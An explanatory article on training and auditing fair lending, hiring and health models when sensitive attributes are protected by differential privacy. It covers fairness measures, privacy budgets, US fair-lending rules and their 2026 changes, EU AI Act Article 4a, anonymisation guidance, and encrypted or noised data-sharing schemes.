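# Training and auditing fair models when sensitive data are protected by differential privacy

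## What privacy and fairness each ask of the data

Banks, employers and hospitals use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, an interview or a place in a treatment programme. Algorithmic fairness studies whether such models treat groups of people differently, and how to correct the ones that do. Nearly all its methods start from a record of each person's *sensitive attribute*, a characteristic such as race, sex or disability by which people judge fairness. Many people would rather not disclose this information, and organisations have good reason to protect it.

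Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that cryptographers introduced in 2006, may offer a way to meet both demands. An algorithm with this guarantee adds calibrated random noise, so that its output describes a population but depends very little on any one member. The *data holder*, such as a compliance team or a regulator, is allowed to see the sensitive attribute. The *modeller* trains the model and is not allowed to see the attribute without noise. The question is how fair a model the modeller can build, and how much of that fairness anyone can verify, when only noised information passes between them.

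### Why leaving the attribute out is not enough

Deleting the sensitive attribute is the simplest way to protect it, but this does not ensure fairness because other features carry the same information. Researchers call this approach *fairness through unawareness*. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) gives the example of a person's name, from which a model can often recover gender or ethnicity. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls such features "redundant encodings", though they are more commonly called proxies.

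The strength of the proxies varies considerably between datasets. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict the sensitive attribute from all the other features. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The AUC for sex was 0.93 in Adult, a standard dataset of US census records, and 0.998 in a collection of chest X-rays. It was 0.79 for age in a German credit dataset and only 0.69 for race in Compas, a dataset of US criminal defendants.

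Strong proxies are harmful when the historical record is biased. To imitate such a record, Ceccon and colleagues relabelled a fifth of the disadvantaged group's favourable outcomes in the training data as unfavourable. They then trained models without the sensitive attribute and tested them on unaltered data. In Adult, where women were the disadvantaged group, the difference between men and women in the true positive rate (the share of people with a favourable true outcome whom the model classifies correctly) rose from 8 points to 21. In Folktables, a set of employment records whose features predict race at an AUC of only 0.68, the difference between racial groups stayed at 5 points.

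Deleting proxies as well as the sensitive attribute may not remove all discrimination. Ceccon and colleagues found that removing correlated features weakened the effect of biased labels. But in the experiments in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023), removing sex and race did not make the models more equitable. Also removing the strongly correlated features from the Adult dataset made every classifier perform worse, and some discrimination remained, because features can encode an attribute in non-linear ways that a correlation check misses. Identifying the proxies also requires comparing features with the sensitive attribute.

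In lending, applying the same rule to everyone can still produce unequal results. Hardt and colleagues examined 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 and applied a single cut-off to all borrowers. Among those who would not have defaulted, Black borrowers were much less likely to clear it than white or Asian borrowers. A lender can correct this by setting a separate cut-off for each group. In their calculation, the single cut-off earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, while cut-offs that gave borrowers who would not default the same chance regardless of race earned 92.8%.

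Choosing those cut-offs requires data that link scores, race and repayment, and so does detecting the problem. Correcting a model and checking it therefore both require the sensitive attribute, but only in aggregate. When decision, group and outcome each take two values, such a check needs only eight proportions, one for each combination. Hardt and colleagues remarked that their correction also needs only aggregate information, which differential privacy could therefore protect.

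### Measures of fairness, and a loan example

Write A for an applicant's group (0 or 1), Y for the true outcome (1 if the applicant would repay) and Ŷ for the model's decision (1 for approval). The *demographic parity gap* is the difference between the groups in the rate of favourable decisions:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

A gap of zero means that the lender approves both groups at the same rate. The lender can compute the gap without data on outcomes, which helps because it never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. But the measure is crude because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, a lender could approve qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other and still have no gap. And if the groups repay at different rates, even a model that predicted repayment perfectly would produce a gap.

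*Equal opportunity* restricts the comparison to people who would repay, and requires equal true positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

*Equalized odds* requires this and also equal false positive rates, meaning equal approval rates among people who would default:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

A perfect predictor satisfies both conditions. Kilbertus sets out the known result that, when groups differ in how often they repay, no imperfect model can satisfy equalized odds and also be calibrated, which means that a given prediction comes true equally often in each group. Somebody therefore has to choose the measure for each case. Hardt and colleagues add that a good score on their own measure does not prove that a model is fair. They offer it as a way to find problems that deserve a closer look.

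The *four-fifths rule* compares rates by division instead of subtraction. A procedure passes if

(selection rate of the group in question) ÷ (selection rate of the most-selected group) ≥ 0.8

The rule comes from 1978 US hiring guidelines, under which federal agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact (US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). A smaller difference can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of employment law, and according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them. Fairness researchers use the ratio well outside hiring, as does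 the example below.

Suppose that 10,000 people apply to a lender for loans, and that the lender's model decides as follows.

| Group | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 8,000 | 4,800 | 60% |
| Group 1 | 2,000 | 800 | 40% |

The demographic parity gap is 60 − 40 = 20 points. The ratio is 40 ÷ 60 = 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule. If group 0's approval rate stayed the same, the lender would have to approve at least 48% of group 1 to pass, which is 160 more people than it approves now. The table contains no repayment data, so we cannot tell from it whether the model satisfies equal opportunity or equalized odds.

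### What differential privacy guarantees

Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, give the standard definition. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's entry, and any set O of possible outputs. A randomised algorithm M is *ε-differentially private* if

P(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ O)

Under differential privacy, changing one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. The number ε is the *privacy budget*, and a smaller budget means more noise and stronger privacy. The factor is 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and 148 at ε = 5. An outsider who knows everyone else's data and starts with even odds on which of two groups an applicant belongs to can be at most 73% sure after seeing an output with ε = 1. With ε = 5 the limit is above 99%, so a budget that large guarantees little in the worst case, though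 an actual attacker may be far less certain. Such budgets are still common in research. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) uses ε = 5 in most of its experiments.

Many algorithms satisfy only a looser version, *(ε, δ)-differential privacy*, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side:

P(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ O) + δ

Approximate differential privacy gives the same protection as pure differential privacy, except that it loosens the bound on probabilities by at most δ. An algorithm that published each record with probability δ would satisfy this definition, and with 10,000 records and δ = 1/10,000, it would expose one person on average. For this reason, Demelius and colleagues note, practitioners usually set δ below one divided by the number of records.

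Both versions limit only the extra leakage that comes from a person's own entry, so someone may still be able to work out that person's race. Jagielski and colleagues observe that if postcode predicts race perfectly, a differentially private computation may reveal that correlation, and a company that knows its customers' postcodes can then infer their race. The proxies that defeat fairness through unawareness therefore also limit what differential privacy can hide. For example, if a hospital's X-rays predict sex with an AUC of 0.998, adding noise to the "sex" column does little to keep patients' sex secret.

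In the *central model*, a trusted data holder computes a result from the true data and adds noise before releasing it. This protects people from everyone who sees the release, but not from the data holder. A standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution whose scale is the most that one person can change the result, divided by ε. One person can change a count by at most one, so the noise in a count has scale 1/ε however many people it covers. In the *local model*, noise is added to each person's record before anyone collects or shares it, which protects people from everyone who receives the record. The usual technique for group membership is randomised response, which reports the true group only with a set probability. The local model requires less trust but is less accurate, because every record has its own noise and the error in a total grows with the square root of the number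 of people.

*Whole-record protection* lets D and D′ differ in everything about one person, so it limits what an output reveals about any part of that person's record. *Attribute-level privacy* lets them differ only in one person's sensitive attribute, so it limits only what an output reveals about that attribute. Jagielski and colleagues formalise this by splitting the dataset into an insensitive part, which stays fixed, and a column of group memberships, where one entry may change. Attribute-level privacy suits a lender that already holds its applicants' incomes and repayment histories and lacks only their race. It would not suit a hospital that wanted to publish a model without exposing its patients' diagnoses. Even whole-record protection covers only one record, and *Can a Model Be Differentially Private and Fair?*, an explainer from the research group Google PAIR, notes that a person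 may contribute many. For someone with three loan applications on file, a guarantee of ε per record weakens to 3ε.

Privacy budgets add up across releases. If one release satisfies ε₁ and a second satisfies ε₂, the two together satisfy ε₁ + ε₂, because the factors e^ε₁ and e^ε₂ multiply. This property, called *composition*, lets the data holder track a limit on the total privacy loss. For example, four audits at ε = 0.5 use at most ε = 2 in total. Some uses of the data, such as tuning a model, are easy to leave out of the sum. Demelius and colleagues tried 384 combinations of training settings for the private models on each of their smaller datasets, and they stress that any such tuning leaks information beyond the final model's budget.

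Differential privacy is *immune to post-processing*, which means that further calculation on a released result cannot weaken its privacy guarantee, as long as the calculation does not use the original data again. This holds because any event in the processed result corresponds to an event in the released one, and the definition already bounds that event's probability. A modeller can therefore compute approval cut-offs from noised counts, and an auditor can correct a statistic for the known effect of the noise, without using any more of the privacy budget.

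### Achieved and measured fairness

Noise can enter at two points, with different consequences. *Achieved fairness* is the model's real gap between the true groups, and *measured fairness* is the gap an auditor computes from the available data. In the loan example, the achieved gap is 20 points, even if an auditor measures a different gap.

The measured gap can differ from the true gap even with perfect group labels, because an auditor sees only a sample of people. With 2,000 applicants in one group and 8,000 in the other, chance alone would typically move the measured gap by about 1.2 percentage points from one batch of applicants to the next. Errors in the labels can distort it far more. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that a model can be exactly fair with respect to the best available guess of each person's group and still be unfair with respect to the true group.

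Suppose, for example, that applicants come in equal numbers from four districts, where group 1 makes up 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% of the applicants. An auditor without the attribute assigns everyone to the majority group of their district, so the first two districts count as group 1 and the last two as group 0. A model that approves everyone from the first and third districts and nobody else approves half of each assigned group, so the measured gap is zero. But it approves 65% of the actual members of group 1 and 35% of the actual members of group 0, an achieved gap of 30 points.

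In this case, the auditor's guesses were systematically wrong, and the errors happened to correlate with the model's decisions. Noise from differential privacy is easier to handle in one respect, because whoever adds it knows its distribution and can publish it. But its effect depends on who uses the noised data. If the lender trains on true group labels and the auditor uses noised ones, the noise changes measured fairness but not how applicants are treated. If the lender trains on noised labels, the noise can change the model itself, and a flawless audit would measure the resulting harm but not remove it. If both use the same noised labels, the model may look fair to the auditor because it fits those labels, even though the gap between the true groups remains.

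## Establishing who may hold and use the sensitive attribute

Someone has to know each applicant's group to audit the lender in the loan example, but US lenders generally may not ask for it outside the mortgage market. The law also limits what a modeller may do with group data, with or without added noise. These limits differ between US lending, the European Union and health care, so a method that a hospital can use may be unlawful for a bank.

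### What US lenders may ask

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, implements the act through Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a lender may not ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in connection with a credit transaction. This in effect imposes fairness through unawareness, although the lender still learns the applicant's name and address.

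Mortgages are the main exception. Most mortgage lenders must ask applicants for their race, ethnicity and sex, and report the answers. Many lenders to small businesses must collect the same details about the owners. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* describes a rule of 1 May 2026 that narrowed the small-business requirement and dropped the data on prices and reasons for denial, so those records will no longer show whether some groups pay more for credit.

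For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, a lender may ask about race only under narrower exceptions, chiefly to test its own compliance. It must then tell applicants why it is asking, that they need not answer, and that federal law forbids it to discriminate based on their answer or refusal to answer. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) found in *The Fair Lending Model* that financial institutions generally lack self-reported race outside mortgages, even though they may collect it. One deterrent may be that a lender that collects the data must also test for discrimination. A lender that asked applicants to randomise their answers would still be asking about race, so it would presumably need the same exception.

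Separate rules govern how a lender uses the data it has. *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* (2014), in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows a lender to consider any information it obtains as long as it does not use it to discriminate on a prohibited basis. This rules out the separate cut-offs by race that Hardt and colleagues calculated, because two applicants with the same score could receive different decisions based on their race.

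It is less clear whether a lender may use race to develop a model that does not take the applicant's race as an input once deployed. US law distinguishes *disparate treatment* (treating people differently because of a protected characteristic) from *disparate impact* (applying a neutral rule that disproportionately harms one group). Many of the firms that Black and colleagues studied read the ban on disparate treatment as forbidding any use of group data in model development. Black and colleagues disagree, but this reading shapes what firms do.

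Differential privacy does not resolve this dispute. It limits what the modeller can learn about any one applicant, but race still influences a model trained on noised race labels. The noise therefore helps somewhat if a lender is worried about disclosing applicants' race, but very little if it is worried about using race.

### Estimating race from surname and address

Lenders that cannot ask about race usually estimate it. The standard method is *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG), which combines census data on surnames with census data on neighbourhoods:

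P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

For example, suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and that the applicant's area is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. The estimated probability that the applicant is Black is then (0.4 × 3) ÷ (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) = 67%. According to Black and colleagues, a CFPB white paper indicated that companies could use BISG, which gave many of them a tacit path to testing, and regulators have accepted the method despite its recognised limitations. They add that having BISG available gives lenders a reason not to collect applicants' own answers.

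The formula assumes that surname and place of residence are independent within each racial group. This fails when, for example, people of the same race but different national origins have different surnames and settle in different places. Marriage and adoption can also give people surnames that don't reflect their ancestry. The method can't infer disability, which one vendor in the study described as much harder to collect data on.

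Even well-calibrated probabilities can produce a badly wrong audit. Suppose a mixed neighbourhood has equal numbers of Black and white applicants, and BISG assigns each applicant a 50% chance of belonging to either group. The lender approves 60% of the white applicants and 40% of the Black applicants. An auditor who weights each decision by the BISG probabilities finds a 50% approval rate for both groups and misses the 20-point gap.

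Inferring race from neighbourhood can also overstate a disparity. Take two neighbourhoods with equal numbers of applicants, one 90% white and the other 90% Black. A lender approves 70% of applicants in the mostly white neighbourhood and 30% in the mostly Black one, regardless of race. The true approval rates are 66% for white applicants and 34% for Black applicants, a gap of 32 points. An auditor who assigns everyone to the majority group of their neighbourhood measures a gap of 40 points.

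If a compliance team applies differential privacy by randomising BISG estimates before sharing them, the auditor can correct for the randomisation but not for the errors in the original estimates. The noise may also protect very little, because BISG needs only a surname, an address and public census tables. A modeller who can see applicants' names and addresses can therefore recompute the estimates without noise.

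### How lenders divide the work

Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators, for up to an hour each, about how lenders test their models. They approached more than 100 people through their own networks and referrals. The participants came from dozens of organisations, but none came from smaller lenders or state regulators. People who agree to discuss their firm's fairness work may also describe it generously, so the study probably overstates how diligent the industry is.

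Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a dedicated fair-lending team. These teams usually start by ranking models by how directly they affect customers. They then review the models' inputs, and some keep green, yellow and red lists of features. Red features are forbidden, and yellow ones need further analysis because they may act as proxies. The teams also run a disparate impact analysis on the riskiest models, such as those that approve loans or set prices. Common measures are the adverse impact ratio, which the four-fifths rule uses, and the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores.

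Beyond these steps, practice varies widely. Testing mostly covers race and sex, though the law protects other characteristics too. One lender compares a model's predictions with each group's past default rates and treats the model as low-risk if it does not widen the historical difference between groups. A model that reproduced a biased record would pass this test. A lawyer at another lender saw little value in statistical tests for models built on ordinary credit data, and the lender often skipped them.

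When a test finds a disparity, many firms look for a *less discriminatory algorithm*, a model that performs about as well with a smaller disparity. Most participants described removing one feature at a time and retraining. A few firms generate thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those whose performance is within 1–2% of the best. Others accept no loss, and one vendor had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. Firms this strict would probably also resist losing performance to privacy noise.

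Many lenders separate the people who build models from the people who test them, and give only the testers access to group data. Lenders adopted this division between modeller and data holder mainly to avoid accusations of disparate treatment, not to protect applicants' privacy. In some firms the modellers may not even see the test results. One engineer said that after a bad result they would "just be told to change the model", without knowing how. Another left a job partly because the compliance team would hardly speak to the modellers.

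Some lenders are loosening the separation. In one arrangement, the modelling team tests for disparities only after it has finished building its best model. In another, modellers use an automated tool that estimates bias without showing them anyone's race. The lender limits how often they may run the tool, because someone who tried 150 versions of a model could start to work out the underlying group data from the results. This limit is a crude privacy budget, since repeated results do leak information, but counting runs does not measure how much each result reveals.

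### The 2026 change to Regulation B

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule removing the *effects test*, Regulation B's term for disparate impact liability, with effect from 21 July. The regulation had recognised the test since 1977. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that opposes the change, explains in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the new text states that the act does not include an effects test. A neutral criterion now breaches the rule only if a lender designs or applies it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage people by a protected characteristic.

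The rule did not change the limits on asking about race, so lenders outside the mortgage market still may not ask freely. But they have lost one of their main federal reasons to estimate race and test their models. That loss could matter a great deal, because the people Black and colleagues interviewed, all before the change, named examinations by regulators as the strongest motive for their work. One lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review".

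Other laws still give lenders a reason to test for disparate impact. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, so lenders can still be liable for it on mortgages and other home loans. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate impact regulation, but the Court's ruling still stands. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, the NCLC points to state laws, including strong ones in California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York.

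New Jersey has gone furthest in codifying disparate impact doctrine. Its Division on Civil Rights adopted a detailed rule on 15 December 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on 3 September 2026. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports the association's argument that the rule violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection and pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions that federal law forbids. No judge had ruled by 4 September 2026. The association also complains that challengers may rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants. If so, a lender without group data on its applicants would struggle to rebut a disparate impact claim based on those figures.

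Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington on 27 May 2026, arguing that the agency had exceeded its authority. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), and the written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in federal court in Boston on 29 October.

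Both suits raise the question of whether the 1974 act itself covers disparate impact. An agency cannot settle that question by rewriting its regulation. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently found that the act does cover it. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the Supreme Court may well decide that it does not, because the act lacks the wording that usually supports such claims. Lenders are subject to the revised rule until a court sets it aside.

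### The conditions in Article 4a of the AI Act

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to *special categories* of personal data. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated text of *Article 4a*, these cover health, genetics, sex life, sexual orientation, race, ethnicity, politics, religion and philosophy, trade union membership, and biometric data used to identify people. Sex and age are not on the list, so a company can usually check for bias between men and women under the ordinary data protection rules, but it needs a specific legal exception to check for racial bias.

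Article 4a of the AI Act permits the processing of sensitive data if it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and meets six conditions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) inserted the article, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. It replaces a narrower provision that covered only providers of *high-risk* AI systems, the class on which the act places its heaviest duties. Article 4a also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models.

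The first is that other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data", cannot serve the purpose effectively. A company must consider artificial records and statistics with added noise before it uses data on people's real ethnicity. As these substitutes improve, using the real data becomes harder to justify. But somebody still needs the real data to produce the substitutes, and the GDPR applies to that step as well.

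The company must also limit reuse of the data by technical means and apply state-of-the-art security and privacy-preserving measures. The text lists pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) as one such measure, and differential privacy seems to qualify too. The company must also keep strict, documented controls on access, so that only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data. A lender that keeps ethnicity with its compliance team and away from its modellers already has some of these controls.

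The fourth condition, which matters most for sharing, is that other parties may not receive the data or gain access to them in any other way. A compliance team and a modelling team in the same company are probably not "other parties" to each other. But the condition appears to prevent an outside organisation that holds people's ethnicity under Article 4a from passing it to a lender that wants to train a fairer model.

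The company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. This rule suits a single correction better than continued monitoring, because a model's error rates can change as its applicants change, and a later audit would need new data. The company must also record why it needed the special-category data and why other data would not have been enough.

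### Whether a randomised label is anonymous

Article 4a's ban on sharing applies only to personal data, so a data holder may pass a randomised ethnicity label to a modeller in another organisation only if the label counts as anonymous. The most relevant guidance is the draft on anonymisation adopted on 7 July 2026 by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities. The draft was open for comments until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

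Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), data are anonymous if they do not relate to an identified or identifiable person. The same file may be personal data for the organisation that sends it and anonymous for the one that receives it. The risk of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it need not be zero. A dataset passes the board's technical test if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or draw a "specific and meaningful" inference about an individual.

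The argument that a randomised label is anonymous depends on that last criterion. The board suggests running the anonymisation twice, once on the full dataset and once without the records of a person it calls John Smith. If an inference about him works equally well both times, it comes from the population and not from his data. The test closely resembles the definition of differential privacy, though the board does not use the term in describing it. When ε is small enough, a randomised label reveals almost nothing about John Smith beyond what population statistics would reveal.

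The argument against this is that each label belongs to a particular person. A lender that receives one label per applicant already knows who each applicant is, so it does not need to re-identify anyone. The data holder calculated John Smith's label from his ethnicity, and without his record there would be no label for him. The board warns that noisy data "may leak information in unexpected ways". If the modeller works on the data holder's instructions, the board judges the data from the data holder's perspective, so they are personal however much noise they contain.

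The size of ε affects which reading is more convincing. With two groups, randomised response reports the true group with probability e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε). Suppose 10% of applicants belong to a minority and the modeller receives a label placing John Smith in it.

| Privacy budget ε | Probability that a label is true | Probability that John Smith is in the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 11% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% |
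| 5 | 99% | 94% |

At ε = 5 the label practically discloses his ethnicity, and it is hard to see how it could be anonymous. At ε = 0.1 it barely changes the probability that he belongs to the group it names. At ε = 1 it more than doubles that probability but is still probably wrong about him. The board asks whether an inference is precise and reliable enough for someone to distinguish a person and treat them differently, but gives no numerical threshold. A cautious data holder would treat labels at ε = 1 as personal data. If applicants randomised their own answers, no organisation would hold their true ethnicity, but there would still be a question of whether a label attached to a named applicant was personal data.

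Noised totals are much more likely to qualify as anonymous, because a table of approval rates by ethnic group has no row for any individual. The board cautions that aggregate data can sometimes reveal individuals, but differential privacy protects against this. The totals would also be enough for many of the checks that need only a few proportions.

### Health records

Hospital staff usually record patients' sex and age, and often their ethnicity, in the course of care. The hospital's analysts can therefore compare a model's error rates between groups directly, without having to guess group membership as a lender does with BISG. Sharing data or a trained model outside the hospital is harder because the rest of the record is as confidential as the group label, and randomising the ethnicity column would not hide a patient's diagnosis.

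Group membership may itself be medical information. To check whether a model serves disabled patients as well as it serves others, a hospital must define the group from health data, and some of the model's inputs may describe the same disability. Attribute-level privacy, which protects only the group label, is therefore a poor fit, and the hospital needs to protect the whole record.

People can still be identified after their names are removed, because long records tend to be unique. The EDPB describes a dataset in which demographic details could identify people only when combined with certain additional medical information. But it suggests that measurements of a patient's physical state may be hard to link to other sources if many patients have similar values and the values change over time.

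Whether data are personal also depends on who receives them. In one of the board's examples, a hospital sends extracts from patient records to an independent research institute. The extracts do not identify anyone by themselves, and the institute decides how to use them. Whether they are personal data for the institute therefore depends on its own means of identifying patients. If the hospital had hired the institute to analyse the records on its behalf, the test would be whether the hospital could identify the patients, which it can.

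Privacy noise is a particular problem in medicine when groups are small. At ε = 0.1, the noise in a count averages about 10 people in either direction. That hardly affects a comparison between 2,000 women and 2,000 men, but it could change a count of 20 patients with a rare disease by half. A hospital's own analysts can check such a group using exact counts, while an outside auditor with only the noisy counts may be unable to tell whether the model treats the group fairly.

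## Choosing between encryption, a trusted data holder and noised release

A lender's modellers can use data on race without seeing anyone's race. They can compute on encrypted data together with another organisation, leave the data with a holder who trains or corrects the model and releases only noised results, or train the model themselves using a randomised group label for each person. These arrangements differ in whom people must trust, what the modellers can still work out, and whether race can be used in decisions about new applicants.

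### Training on encrypted attributes

*Secure multi-party computation* lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data while each sees only its own data and the result. *Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) used it to train fair models. There, the modeller holds each applicant's features and repayment record, and a regulator takes part in the calculation. Neither sees the applicant's race, because the applicant splits it into two numbers, called *secret shares*, and sends one to each.

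Suppose shares run from 0 to 99 and then start again at 0, like the hours on a clock. An applicant in group 1 picks a random number, say 63, and sends it to the regulator. She sends 38 to the lender, because 63 + 38 = 101, which wraps round to 1. Either number alone could just as easily come from a member of group 0. If a few dozen applicants do this, the lender and the regulator can each add up their own shares, and the two totals together give the number of applicants in group 1 without revealing who they are. The real system works the same way with 2^64 values instead of 100.

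The two parties can add shares without communicating, but they must communicate to multiply them, and training a model takes many multiplications. Kilbertus and colleagues trained logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per feature, under a constraint based on the ratio in the four-fifths rule. On a laptop, ten passes through the data took 1 minute for 512 records of German borrowers and 111 minutes for 65,536 records of police stops. These times exclude some one-off preparation, and ordinary training is several orders of magnitude faster.

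Accuracy stayed within 4 percentage points of a standard method's, though the researchers measured it mostly on an unencrypted copy of the calculation. The most difficult dataset was Compas, where they constrained seven attributes at once. One of those attributes applied to only ten people in the training data, and the model tended to predict the negative outcome for everyone.

Checking a finished model took less than a second on every dataset. If the model passes, the regulator receives a digital fingerprint of it without seeing the model itself. An applicant who suspects that the lender has since switched models can ask the regulator to check whether the certified model gives the same decision.

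Applicants don't have to trust either party with their race, but they must trust the two not to pool their shares, which would reveal everyone's race. The security proof also assumes that both follow the protocol. The same method can hide applicants' other features from the modeller with about twice the computation, but a modeller who cannot see the data will struggle to spot errors in them.

Some lenders keep protected data with a compliance team, away from the modellers. For these lenders, *CryptoCredit* (de Castro, Chen and Polychroniadou, 2020) uses *fully homomorphic encryption*, which allows calculation on data without decrypting them. The compliance team encrypts the whole dataset and sends it to the modellers, who see only the column names. They train on the encrypted data and return an encrypted model, which only the compliance team can decrypt.

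The compliance team then looks for proxies by comparing a model trained without the protected attribute to one that includes it. In census records of 30,162 people, adding age to the model significantly changed the weights for being widowed and never having married. After the researchers reduced marital status to married or unmarried, adding age no longer changed any weight significantly, and accuracy stayed at 83%. This test can miss unfairness, because a feature can have the same weight in both models and still lead to different approval rates across groups.

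Training one logistic regression on encrypted data took about 45 minutes. Only three of those minutes were spent on the training calculations, and the rest on keeping the encrypted numbers usable. The compliance team could avoid most of this maintenance by taking part in the calculation. Larger models remain difficult to train this way. According to *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (2026), fully homomorphic encryption has prohibitive overhead for training that needs many rounds.

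Monitoring a model that is already in use requires much less computation. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) used secret shares to compute fairness measures for a large European job platform, and processed 1.78 million applications in about 46 minutes. But the platform itself acted as the third party, and it used only age and gender, which candidates had already provided. In the full design, an independent third party would ask candidates for attributes such as ethnicity after the hiring decision, because applicants can rarely consent freely when an employer asks for such data.

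That design depends on people volunteering their data. For *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data*, He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026) surveyed 833 job seekers in Europe. The job seekers trusted research centres more than companies, and preferred having their data split between parties to having it only anonymised. When asked directly what mattered, they put privacy risks first, but when choosing between concrete schemes they gave more weight to the fairness goal and to payment. The choices were hypothetical, so actual participation could be quite different.

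### Why encryption is not enough

Jagielski and colleagues argue that secure computation gives the wrong guarantee if the aim is to stop a company from learning individuals' race. It ensures that the company learns nothing beyond its own data and the finished model, but it doesn't limit what the company can infer from that model.

Jagielski and colleagues give the example of a support-vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes. The model is stored as the training records that fix the boundary's position, called *support vectors*. If race is one of the features, a lender that trains such a model under perfect encryption still learns the race of everyone whose record is a support vector, even if race is unrelated to everything else in the data and the lender could not have guessed it. Jagielski and colleagues add that similar leaks can occur when race is not an input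 to the model, and that other researchers have recovered training records from neural networks.

The example is extreme. The models in *Blind Justice* do not take race as an input and have a few dozen weights, so they probably reveal little about any one applicant, but the protocol does not guarantee this. Kilbertus accepts that encryption and differential privacy protect against different things, and that the protocols do not stop a modeller from inferring the sensitive attribute statistically.

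Exact statistics can reveal individuals' sensitive data in the same way. Suppose an encrypted monitoring system reports that 3 of the 10 applicants for a job are women, and the next day that 4 of 11 are. The employer now knows that the newest applicant is a woman. Requiring a minimum number of applicants does not solve this, because the employer can do the same subtraction with 1,000 applicants.

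Encryption and noised release can be combined. In *PrivFairFL* (Pentyala, Neophytou and colleagues, 2022), people split their data between several servers, which jointly count how many people fall into each combination of group and outcome. The servers also generate Laplace noise inside the encrypted calculation and release only the noised counts, so no server sees the true counts or the noise. The result is as accurate as if a trusted data holder had added the noise, without needing one. People still have to trust the servers not to collude. In one three-server scheme the paper describes, any two servers could together reconstruct the data.

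Jagielski and colleagues likewise suggest that a regulator could run their private training algorithms under encryption. Encryption then protects the data during the calculation, and the noise limits what the result reveals. An organisation that already has a trusted data holder needs only the noise.

### Leaving the attribute with a data holder

Under the central model, the data holder can either release a few noised proportions, which the modeller uses to set approval cut-offs, or train a complete model itself and release that. People must trust the data holder not to misuse or lose the data, but this approach gives the most accurate results for a given privacy budget and needs no special cryptography. The data holder also needs some modelling skill and, to train a model, access to applicants' other features.

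Even brief answers from the data holder can reveal someone's group if no noise is added. In *A Distributed Fair Machine Learning Framework with Private Demographic Data Protection*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2019) proposed a scheme that they say needs fewer resources than encryption. The modeller generates many random models and sends their predictions to the data holder. The data holder replies with a list of the models whose predictions have a low enough covariance with the sensitive attribute, and the modeller combines these into one accurate model.

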